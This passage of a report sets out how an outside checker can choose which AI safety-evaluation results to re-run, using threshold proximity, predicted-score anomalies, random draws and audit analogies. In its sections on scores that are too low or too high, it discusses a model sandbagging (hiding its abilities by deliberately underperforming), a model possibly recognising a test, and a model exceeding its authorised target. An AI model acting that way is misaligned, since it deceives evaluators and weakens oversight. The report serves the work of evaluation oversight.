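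None of this is direct evidence about AI developers. A checker could look for the same pattern in AI evaluations with a density test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. The test sorts results into narrow bins by their distance from the cutoff and counts the results in each bin. It then fits one smooth curve to the counts below the cutoff and another to the counts above. If the gap between the curves at the cutoff is large compared with its standard error, people have probably pushed results across the cutoff. McCrary tried the test on votes in the US House of Representatives, where party leaders can count votes in advance, and found that bills narrowly passed far more often than they narrowly failed. He found no such jump in popular elections to the House, which nobody can control so precisely.

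A single AI developer reports far too few results for this test. Of 40 results, perhaps four lie within five points of their thresholds, and all four would fall on the safe side by luck one time in 16. If manipulation made scores just below a threshold twice as common as scores just above, a checker would need roughly 55 near-threshold results for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At four per release, collecting them would take more than a dozen releases, and the results within one release aren't independent of each other.

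Scores could also cluster below thresholds for innocent reasons. Developers usually set thresholds beyond what their current models can do, so each new model approaches them from below. Developers also retire tests once models do well on them. For now, a checker can learn more by asking for the logs of every run of a near-threshold test, including the runs the developer discarded, and seeing whether the reported run was the lowest.

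### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

In 2026 Anthropic reported a result just below its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and an outside evaluator examined it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline pace. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. This criterion covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

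In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, which can affect the result when a survey is small.

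The August report covered models up to July 15. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but that progress had not yet doubled. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's clearest evaluations had become saturated.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

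On November 5, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what they called the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

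The same day, METR published a second study, on the pace of progress by October. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to Brinsa, since October 2025 the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

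An estimate of 1.9 is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 2. If the interval is a 95% interval, σ is about 17% of the estimate, and the gap between 1.9 and 2 is about 5%. The threshold is then only about a third of a standard deviation above the estimate, and by the formula, the chance that the true rate reaches it is a little under 40%.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period before late 2025 might also have made the later rise look larger. Drawing on other evidence as well, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast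 wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, but had substantial doubt about that figure too.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with the policy's conditions and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

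While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic revised its account in filings with the SEC. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred in the past, and in an amended filing it said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the next day, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, as Zinner reports. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

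METR re-analysed internal evidence rather than re-running the evaluations. It used Anthropic's benchmark scores, training metrics and interviews with staff, and neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. A re-run could have narrowed the error in each model's score, but it would not have settled the question, because the larger doubts were about the baseline, the choice of models and assumptions, and how much of the speed-up came from AI.

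The case supports looking first at results close to a threshold, since the public phrase "less than a factor of 2" described an estimate of 1.97. It is not evidence that developers fake such results, because Anthropic had recorded its doubts in the private report it gave METR. The public version omitted the size of the gap, so a checker should ask every developer for the estimate and its uncertainty, and never accept only a statement that a model is below the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders would have had difficulty checking METR's reasoning.

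### Large errors far below the threshold

Very large errors are almost impossible under a bell curve, but real mistakes don't follow one. A model may score 10% because a tool it needed never started, or because it refused most of the tasks. For the reported 30%, the formula with sampling error alone puts the chance of an error large enough to cross the threshold at less than one in a billion, but the test software is surely more likely than that to have failed.

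A checker can correct for this by allowing a small chance that the test was badly broken. Suppose this chance is 5%, the true score on a broken test is equally likely to be anywhere between the reported score and 100%, and the only other uncertainty is sampling error. The chance that the true score reaches the 50% threshold is then about 17% for a reported 46%, 4% for a reported 30% and 3% for a reported 3%. The score nearest the threshold is still the best candidate for a re-run, but its chance is only about five times that of the 30% score. Once a score is well below the threshold, its exact distance has little effect on this chance.

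Weak elicitation is a more common cause of large errors than broken software. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting and giving models tools. Most of them improved performance on a relevant benchmark by as much as training with five times the computing power would have, and some by as much as 20 times. These figures don't translate into percentage points on a particular test, and developers have since built many of the techniques into their models. Still, the figures show that b can be large enough to matter even when a score looks comfortably low.

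Weak elicitation tends to affect many results at once, so the checker can learn about several tests by re-running one. Suppose the developer used the same basic set-up for ten hacking tests, and the score on one rises by 15 points when the checker repeats it with better tools. If the checker then raises b from 5 to 15 for the other nine and leaves the uncertainty at 10 points, the chance that a test with a reported score of 30% has a true score above 50% goes from 8% to about 32%. A result that had seemed safe is now a strong candidate for a re-run. The checker should therefore recalculate the chances as its first results come in, rather than commit its whole budget to a list drawn up at the start.

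### Early-warning margins

Many developers set a line below the danger level, and a score above that line leads to closer testing or to preparations for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, uses "alert thresholds". The gap between the line and the danger level leaves a margin for weak elicitation and for progress before the next round of tests.

An early-warning line changes which results are close enough to a line for a small error to matter. Suppose that in the invented case the developer keeps its capability threshold at 50% but starts to prepare stronger safeguards at 35%. A score of 33% is 17 points below the capability threshold, but a small error in it could now change what the developer does. The margin between the two lines already allows for better elicitation, so the checker should leave b out when it measures the distance to the lower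 line. With sampling error alone, the chance that the 33% should have been 35% or more is about 27%. The score of 46% is too far above the early-warning line for an ordinary error to matter there, but it is still close to the capability threshold. To identify the results near a line, a checker needs the policy's full list of lines, including those that trigger only further tests.

The margin between the early-warning line and the capability threshold should be wider when models improve faster. If scores on a test rise by two points a month and the developer tests every three months, it needs a margin of six points for progress alone, or 12 if progress doubles. If it keeps the six-point margin after progress doubles, models will pass from below the early-warning line to above the capability threshold between tests. Near-threshold re-runs then come too late, because the model that scored just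 below the line in the last round is no longer the one in use.

Anthropic's policy deals with this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Much of the evidence comes from what the company's filing calls "lagging indicators", since the research behind a model is finished before the model's benchmark scores exist. The rule lets the company act earlier, but a re-run can't check a forecast. A checker can compare the developer's predictions for its previous models with how those models turned out, which would at least show whether the forecasts are usually too low.

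### Reworded thresholds

The formula also assumes that T is fixed. In its August report, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports Anthropic as saying that its models may provide significant uplift to such people but do not meet the new threshold. Models that were arguably over the old threshold are therefore below the new one, which required no change in their test scores.

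A developer may have good reason to reword a threshold, such as when the old wording is too vague to apply or covers harmless abilities. thezvi, who is generally critical of such changes, accepts that developers must be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. He found the new wording on automated research harder to parse but acceptable. He worries that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to a weapon, and he wants a much higher bar for changes made when a model is about to cross a threshold.

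Vague wording in a threshold adds to the total uncertainty just as sampling error does, so a checker can include it in the formula. Suppose the developer's staff disagree about what "significantly help" means in terms of the test, and their answers imply a threshold of 50% with a standard deviation of five points. For the reported 46%, with no allowance for elicitation, σ rises from 3.5 to 6.1 points and the chance that the model is above the threshold doubles from 13% to 26%. The developer can reduce this part of the uncertainty by saying in advance what score would count, but a re-run can't reduce it.

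When a threshold changes, the checker can calculate how far the result is from the threshold under both versions, starting with the wording in force when the developer ran the test. A result that crosses the old threshold but not the new one should stay near the top of the list, because the developer's decision now depends on the new wording as well as the score. A re-run can confirm the score, but the developer still has to explain why it changed the threshold, and the date of the change shows whether it already knew the result.

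## When is a score anomalous enough to check?

A broken test can give a dangerous model a score far below the threshold, and a checker who starts with near-threshold results will seldom look there. The model's other scores may still reveal the error. If a model beats its predecessor on every coding test but scores 10% on a hacking test where the predecessor scored 40%, the hacking test probably went wrong. The 10% is anomalous, meaning it is far from what a checker would predict from other evidence about the same model. To rank results by how anomalous they are, a checker needs a prediction for each one and an estimate of how far off that prediction could be.

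### How auditors look for odd figures

Financial auditors routinely make such comparisons, which they call analytical procedures. One example in the PCAOB's *AS 2305* compares a company's total salaries with its number of employees. If the total is too high, someone may be making unauthorized payments, even if each payment looks normal by itself.

A financial auditor predicts a figure from sources such as earlier years, budgets and industry data, and decides how far the reported figure can differ from the prediction without further investigation. If the difference is larger than that, the auditor asks the managers to explain it and usually checks their explanation against other evidence. If they can't explain it, the auditor does more tests. For an AI score, the obvious further test is a re-run.

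The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider whether the data behind a prediction come from outside the company. If the same faulty software ran all ten of a developer's hacking tests, all ten scores may be low, and none will look odd next to the others. Auditors tend to catch more errors with detailed predictions than with broad ones, so predicting monthly figures generally works better than predicting annual ones. A checker can similarly predict a score for each type of task in a test, because a high score on one type can hide a failure on another.

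### Predicting one score from others

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used to measure Anthropic's progress, turns this pattern into a formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

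expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On the ARC-AGI benchmark, D is 145.4 and α is 0.21, so a model with an index of 150 should score about 72%. Suppose its developer reports 46%. As with the distance from a threshold, the checker divides the gap by its uncertainty:

z = (s − ŝ) / σ

Here s is the reported score, ŝ is the predicted score and σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error. Part of that error is benchmark noise, for which Epoch uses a standard deviation of 2n√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and n is the standard deviation when μ is 50%. If n is 10 points, the standard deviation is 9 points when μ is 72%. Uncertainty in the index also contributes to the error. Each index point moves the expected score by about 4.2 percentage points, so if the index has a standard deviation of 2 points, it contributes about 8.5 percentage points. Together the two sources make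 σ about 12.4 points, so z is −26/12.4, or −2.1.

The checker calculates z for every result and ranks the results by the size of z. When estimating the model's capability, the checker has to leave out the score being checked, because a false score would pull the prediction toward itself.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) measured how accurate such predictions can be. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model, roughly its general ability and its relative strength on certain kinds of task, accounted for most of the differences in scores. When they hid half of each model's scores, their program, BenchPress, predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

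They also ran a test closer to a checker's job. For each of 27 models, they gave BenchPress only data from models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last two figures are somewhat too low, because the calculation counts each known score as a perfect prediction.

If errors followed a bell curve, a median error of 4.8 points would mean a standard deviation of about 7 points and a 90% interval of about ±12 points. Large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos based their 90% intervals on the errors BenchPress had made on other hidden scores.

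Predictions were less accurate for benchmarks that few models had been tested on, that didn't correlate closely with any other benchmark, or on which scores varied widely. They were also less accurate for models without similar, recent models in the data. A developer's private biology test may have been run only on its own last few models, so predictions for it are likely to be less accurate too. The checker should ask for every earlier score on such a test and use a wide interval.

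Hacking tests are easier to predict. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cybersecurity index that draws on 34 additional benchmarks. Tests in which a model uses tools over many steps can be less predictable. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the typical error was about 6 points on a 100-point scale, but it reached 22 points on at least one benchmark.

A gap may also reflect what a developer trains its models to do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same kind of formula to 179 models. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The paper treats this as weak evidence of specialization. If a developer's last four models all scored about eight points higher than predicted on coding, the checker should add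 eight points to the prediction for the fifth.

A language model's prediction of a score is less useful for this check than its low error suggests. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points when Zeng and Papailiopoulos showed it the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when they hid the names. With the names visible, it may have used published scores it had memorized, and a prediction copied from the reported score can't show that the score is anomalous.

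### Scores that are too low

On a test of dangerous ability, an unexpectedly low score is more worrying than an unexpectedly high one, because it may lead the developer to apply too little protection. The score may be low only because the model refused the tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 several outside organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Refusals and handoffs like these can also lower the score in a checker's own re-run.

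Weak elicitation can have an equally large effect. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. The score tripled once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI investigated the anomaly, but it had a commercial reason to want a higher score. A developer has less reason to investigate when a low score spares it from adding safeguards.

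Software faults are the simplest explanation, and the checker can often find them by counting the tasks that the logs show ended in an error. Sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms, is much harder to find. Anthropic argued that sandbagging would serve few of a misaligned model's purposes, because people use a model less if it seems weak. METR disagreed, saying that a model might want to hide its abilities or mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

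An exact re-run would probably reproduce a sandbagged score. The checker would have to change the set-up, for instance by training the model on similar tasks, and see whether the score jumps. The prediction should also rely partly on tests that neither the model nor the developer has much reason to fail. Ordinary coding benchmarks, for example, are useful for predicting hacking scores because developers want to do well on them.

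### Scores that are too high

An unexpectedly high score may mean the model had access to the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The test environment had apparently exposed the code's history, where a model could find the fixes.

Faulty grading can raise or lower a score. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found 63 wrong answers in the answer key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). If the rest of the key is right, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 98.8%. A higher score would mean the model had matched some of the wrong answers, probably because it had memorized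 the key.

An unexpectedly good result on a test of good behavior could put the public at risk, whereas an inflated score on a hacking test may lead only to unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of runs of a new test, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Better training could explain the improvement, but Astra might also have recognized the test, so a change that large deserves a check before anyone relies on it.

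### Warning signs that need no prediction

Some warning signs appear in the developer's own report. If it omits the sample size, the checker can't tell how much a score might vary by chance. The sampling error on the invented score of 46% would be 3.5 points with 200 tasks but 11 points with 20. Missing tasks are another warning sign. The Decoder reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of 500 SWE-bench problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical trouble. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70%, but its score on the full test would be 66.8% if it failed the other 23.

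Staff surveys need the same scrutiny. METR also objected to the framing of Anthropic's survey on automated research, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A change to a score after publication is another reason to look closer. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI altered several of Astra's results after first publishing its announcement on September 3, 2026, and that some of them went up. A developer may be correcting an honest mistake, but the checker should ask what changed and whether the same mistake affected other scores.

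### When an outside test disagrees

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI measured about 10%. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard deviation of the gap from sampling error is about 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that, too large to be plausibly due to chance.

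BusinessGhana reported several explanations. Epoch noted that the problem sets differed and suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, had tested the December version. It said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use.

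Both scores could therefore have been right, each for its own model. Epoch's score was a guide to the o3 that users could buy, but it wasn't a re-run of the December result. Epoch's ranking was also odd, because it put o3 behind the smaller o3-mini, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. When two tests disagree, a checker shouldn't assume that the outside one is right.

The dispute was also about trust. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about its relationship with OpenAI.

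A similar gap appeared with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but this time the outside tester published both figures at once. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when reasoning effort was set to none. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, so part of the apparent progress came from the change of harness. For a safety decision, though, the higher score is the better guide, because it shows what the model can do with good tools.

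### How often a flag is right

When errors are rare, most of the results that even a good test flags will usually be sound. Suppose that 2 of a developer's 40 results are wrong, and that the checker's test flags 80% of wrong results and 10% of sound ones. On average, it will flag 1.6 wrong results and 3.8 sound ones. About 30% of the flagged results are then wrong, compared with 5% of all results, so re-running a flagged result is about six times as likely to find an error as re-running one chosen at random. At eight person-days each, re-running all the flagged results would take about 43 of the checker's 80 person-days.

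| Wrong results among 40 | Average number of flags | Share of flags that are right | Blind pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 17% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 47% | 10% |
| 8 | 9.6 | 67% | 20% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic for tests of dangerous ability. The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which compared its own measurements on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with the published scores of eight models from different developers. None differed significantly, and the published scores were only 0.7 points higher on average. This is reassuring about large errors on a well-known public benchmark. But with only eight results, all would agree about one time in 20 even if 31% of published scores were wrong by a detectable amount. With standard errors of two to three points, Epoch would also miss most small errors.

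The 80% catch rate is plausible only for large errors. Suppose σ is 7 points and the checker flags every gap of more than about 12 points, which would flag 10% of sound results if prediction errors followed a bell curve. The checker would then catch 80% of errors of about 17 points. In the invented cyberattack test, the crashed tasks lowered the score by only 4.5 points, and the checker would catch an error of that size about 17% of the time. If both wrong results had errors that small, only 8% of the flagged results would actually be wrong. Because small errors matter near a threshold, searching for anomalies can't replace re-running near-threshold results.

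### Real jumps and careful fakes

A sound result can look anomalous because the model is much better than earlier ones. On the same standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Astra scored 62.7%. A prediction based on earlier models would probably have flagged Astra's score, even though the benchmark's owner had measured it. Such false alarms will be most common when models improve fastest, which is also when checkers have the least time.

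Re-running an evaluation can be worthwhile even when the jump in score is real, since a checker would want to confirm a sudden gain in a dangerous ability. A checker short on time can first see whether scores on related tests rose too. A model that has become much better at hacking should do better on several hacking tests, while a leaked answer key usually raises the score on only one.

False results that look normal are a more serious problem. The code for BenchPress is public, so a developer inventing a score could calculate the expected one and report something close to it. The PCAOB warns that analytical procedures alone are not well suited to detecting fraud, because managers who override a company's controls can also distort the relationships that auditors examine. An honest developer can cause a milder version of this problem if it looks for mistakes only when a score is surprising,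 because it will miss mistakes that produce expected scores. Random checks can still catch these false results, because the chance of selecting a result doesn't depend on whether it looks normal.

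## Why keep a random share, and how large should it be?

A developer that knows how a checker ranks results can roughly predict which ones the checker will never reach. If the checker can re-run 10 of 40 results and always takes the top 10 on its list, the developer could misstate any of the other 30 without risk. To prevent this, the checker can set aside part of its budget, the random share, for results it picks at random.

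### What a random draw is for

The simplest reason to keep a random share is deterrence. If the checker draws five of the 40 results at random, each has a one-in-eight chance of a re-run. A developer that misstated one result in every release would usually go undetected in any single release. Over eight releases, the checker would have a 66% chance of catching it at least once, if a re-run always exposes the error. To deter a false result at one-in-eight odds, the penalty for being caught has to be more than eight times the developer's gain. A public correction of a safety score might be a large enough penalty, but a private note to the developer wouldn't be.

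A checker may also want to know how often the developer's results are wrong. If it re-runs the ten most suspicious of 40 results and finds three errors, it learns little about the other 30. If it had picked the ten at random, three errors would suggest that roughly 30% of the whole list is wrong. Such estimates are very imprecise when the sample is small. If five random re-runs all match the developer's figures, as many as 17 of the 40 results could still be wrong, because a random sample of five would miss all 17 errors about 5% of the time.

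Random re-runs can also reveal kinds of error that the checker hasn't thought of. Suppose a grading program mislabels some answers, but the score looks ordinary and is far from any threshold, so no risk criterion would lead the checker to re-run the test. If a random re-run exposes the fault, the checker can look at every other test that used the same program and add shared grading software to its criteria. A single re-run can be enough to find such a fault, whereas estimating the error rate takes dozens.

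### The chance of finding an error

If each result has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the probability that n random re-runs find at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n results are sound. This formula suits a very long list, where one draw hardly affects the next. A single release produces a short list, and the checker never draws the same result twice, so every sound result it removes makes the errors a larger part of what remains. If K of N results are wrong, the probability is

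P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose again that 2 of the 40 results are wrong, and the checker re-runs five at random. The chance of leaving out the first wrong result is 35/40, and the chance of then leaving out the second is 34/39. Multiplying the two gives a 76% chance of missing both, so the checker has a 24% chance of finding at least one. Re-running 10 results raises this to 44%, and re-running 20 raises it to 76%. To reach 90%, the checker would have to re-run 27 results, about two-thirds of the list.

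Few checkers would choose all their re-runs at random. If a checker draws two of its ten re-runs at random, those two will catch at least one of the two errors only about 10% of the time. A small random share is therefore unlikely to catch errors on a short list, and a checker shouldn't present a clean draw as evidence that the other results are sound. Deliberate deception is especially hard to rule out this way, since five random draws will miss a single false result among 40 seven times in eight. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be able to rule out material deception only at the highest of their four assurance levels.

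*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) comes closer than most AI proposals to explaining how to draw a sample, though it deals with researchers' understanding of their work rather than test scores. AI now writes most of the code at leading developers, so the paper proposes audits to test whether the people responsible for a piece of research still understand it. The auditor picks a contribution, such as a change to the training method, and questions the team, whose members can't use AI to produce their answers. If they fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work.

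Auditors would have wide discretion over what to examine, but Bodkin and colleagues advise making a portion of the audits random or stratified (spread across groups such as the company's research teams) so that auditors can track trends reliably. They don't say how large that portion should be, but they include a table of how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure, calculated with the formula for independent draws. The figures in brackets below are the numbers needed for a list of only 40 items, calculated with the formula for a finite list.

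| Share of items that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 (12) | 45 (27) | 90 (36) |
| 10% | 7 (7) | 22 (17) | 44 (27) |
| 25% | 3 (3) | 9 (8) | 17 (13) |

Bodkin and colleagues mainly worry about a systematic loss of understanding, which would affect many contributions at once. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits every three months give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Misstated evaluation results may be much rarer, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors need risk cues to find problems early when failure rates are lower.

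### Random and targeted tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has much more experience combining the two approaches. It aims its ordinary audits at tax returns that seem likely to yield more money. Its National Research Program audits a random sample, mainly to estimate the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time (the tax gap). The IRS also uses the random audits to build the formula that scores returns for ordinary audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, note that it doesn't use the ordinary audits for this. That makes sense because a formula trained only on returns that already looked suspicious would have little chance to learn about other kinds of cheating.

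The IRS's random sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 12,800 for 2006 and 4,000 for 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The IRS now draws 1,500 returns from the whole population, so that every return has some chance of selection, and picks another 2,500 with more emphasis on high risk and high income. Officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the tax gap estimate less certain, especially for particular groups. For example, the old sample included more than 2,500 people who claimed a tax credit for low earners, while the new one has fewer than 500.

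Henderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at the IRS, tested how much money random selection costs. They treated the program's audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Choosing every return at random recovered $12.7 million over the period. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield recovered $43.6 million, but the resulting estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Choosing 10% of the returns at random and the rest by predicted yield recovered $41.3 million, a drop small enough to be noise, and reduced the error to 6.1%.

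This is good evidence that a modest random share can be cheap, but 10% of 600 is 60 audits a year, and an estimate based on those random audits alone was typically off by more than a third. The 6.1% figure came from a statistical model that used all the audits and 500 facts about each return. A checker with ten re-runs has nothing comparable, so it should not expect a useful error rate from one random pick, only deterrence and an occasional surprise.

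Tax auditors also miss some of the cheating on the returns they examine. To allow for this, the IRS applies a statistical adjustment that nearly doubles its estimate of underreported individual income tax, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Re-runs have the same limitation. An exact re-run can't expose weak elicitation, so the error rate the checker calculates is a minimum.

### How inspectors choose which audits to review

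Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB. The PCAOB reviews a selection of each accounting firm's audits. It picks most of them by risk and the rest at random, to keep the selection unpredictable (PCAOB, *Basics of Inspections*). At the firms it inspects annually, the random share was between 16% and 21% over three years (PCAOB, *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025).

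The random picks also let the PCAOB test its own risk criteria. In 2024, its staff expected to report serious deficiencies in about 37% of the audits they had chosen by risk and 19% of those they had chosen at random, so the criteria seemed to work. In 2023 the figures were 40% and 39%, so choosing by risk found serious deficiencies hardly more often than choosing at random. Which firms happened to be picked at random could explain part of the change between the two years.

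The random picks at a single firm are too few to support much of a conclusion. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits: 48 that inspectors chose by risk, 12 random ones and four that a specialist team selected. All three audits with serious deficiencies were among the 48, a rate of about 6%. If the same rate applied to the random picks, there would be a 46% chance that none of the 12 had serious deficiencies. The PCAOB warns that its selection as a whole is not a representative sample of the firm's work.

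This became a practical problem in August 2026. The combined rate of serious deficiencies at the four largest firms had fallen from 20% to 8% in a year, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) finds the drop far too large to be due to chance. The post asks whether the firms had really improved, or the regulator had become more lenient under political pressure or changed how it selected audits. Its author leans toward leniency but concedes that this is speculation. A large enough random sample, drawn the same way every year, would have ruled out a change in selection as the explanation, but not leniency, because inspectors can be lenient on randomly chosen audits too.

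The random share may soon matter more. In April 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said that inspectors should use audit firms' own internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Those assessments would give inspectors information they otherwise lack, but a firm could also use them to steer inspectors away from its weakest work. A checker takes the same risk when it asks an AI developer which results the developer doubts, and choosing some results at random can limit that risk.

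### When to make the draw, and how to prove it was fair

The checker should draw the random sample only after the developer has submitted its final results. If the developer knew in advance which tests would be re-run, it could take great care over those five and neglect the other 35. If it could still edit its report after the draw, it could correct the five and leave other errors in place. The PCAOB selects from completed audits for this reason among others, and audit firms have no say in the choice. It is also cutting the time firms have to finalize their files after an audit report from 45 days to 14, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper changes.

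Bodkin and colleagues add two rules that carry over well to re-runs. First, auditors may drop a planned comprehension audit if they decide after some preparation that it isn't worthwhile, but they must go ahead with any they selected at random. If a checker swapped difficult random picks for easier ones, all the difficult tests would gradually become safe from re-runs. Second, the audited team gets too little notice to study for the meeting, and if the meeting doesn't happen in time, the auditors record that they were unable to assess the work. If a developer fails to provide access for a re-run, the checker should likewise report that and not quietly draw another result.

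Outsiders may still suspect that the checker picked convenient results and called them random. The checker can prove otherwise by selecting results with a random number from a source that neither it nor the developer controls, such as a state lottery or a randomness beacon (a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed intervals).

1. Before the developer submits anything, the checker announces how many results it will draw, which public number it will use and when that number will appear.
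2. The developer submits its final results, numbered from 1 to 40. The checker publishes a hash of the file, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the file.
3. When the public number appears, the checker combines it with each result's number, computes a hash of each combination and re-runs the five results with the lowest hashes.

Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same five numbers without seeing the confidential results. An official with access to the file can check that it matches the published hash and that the checker re-ran the right tests. The developer has to submit its file before the public number appears, because otherwise it could rearrange the list until the draw missed a false result. The checker should not choose the number itself, because it could try several until it got an easy selection.

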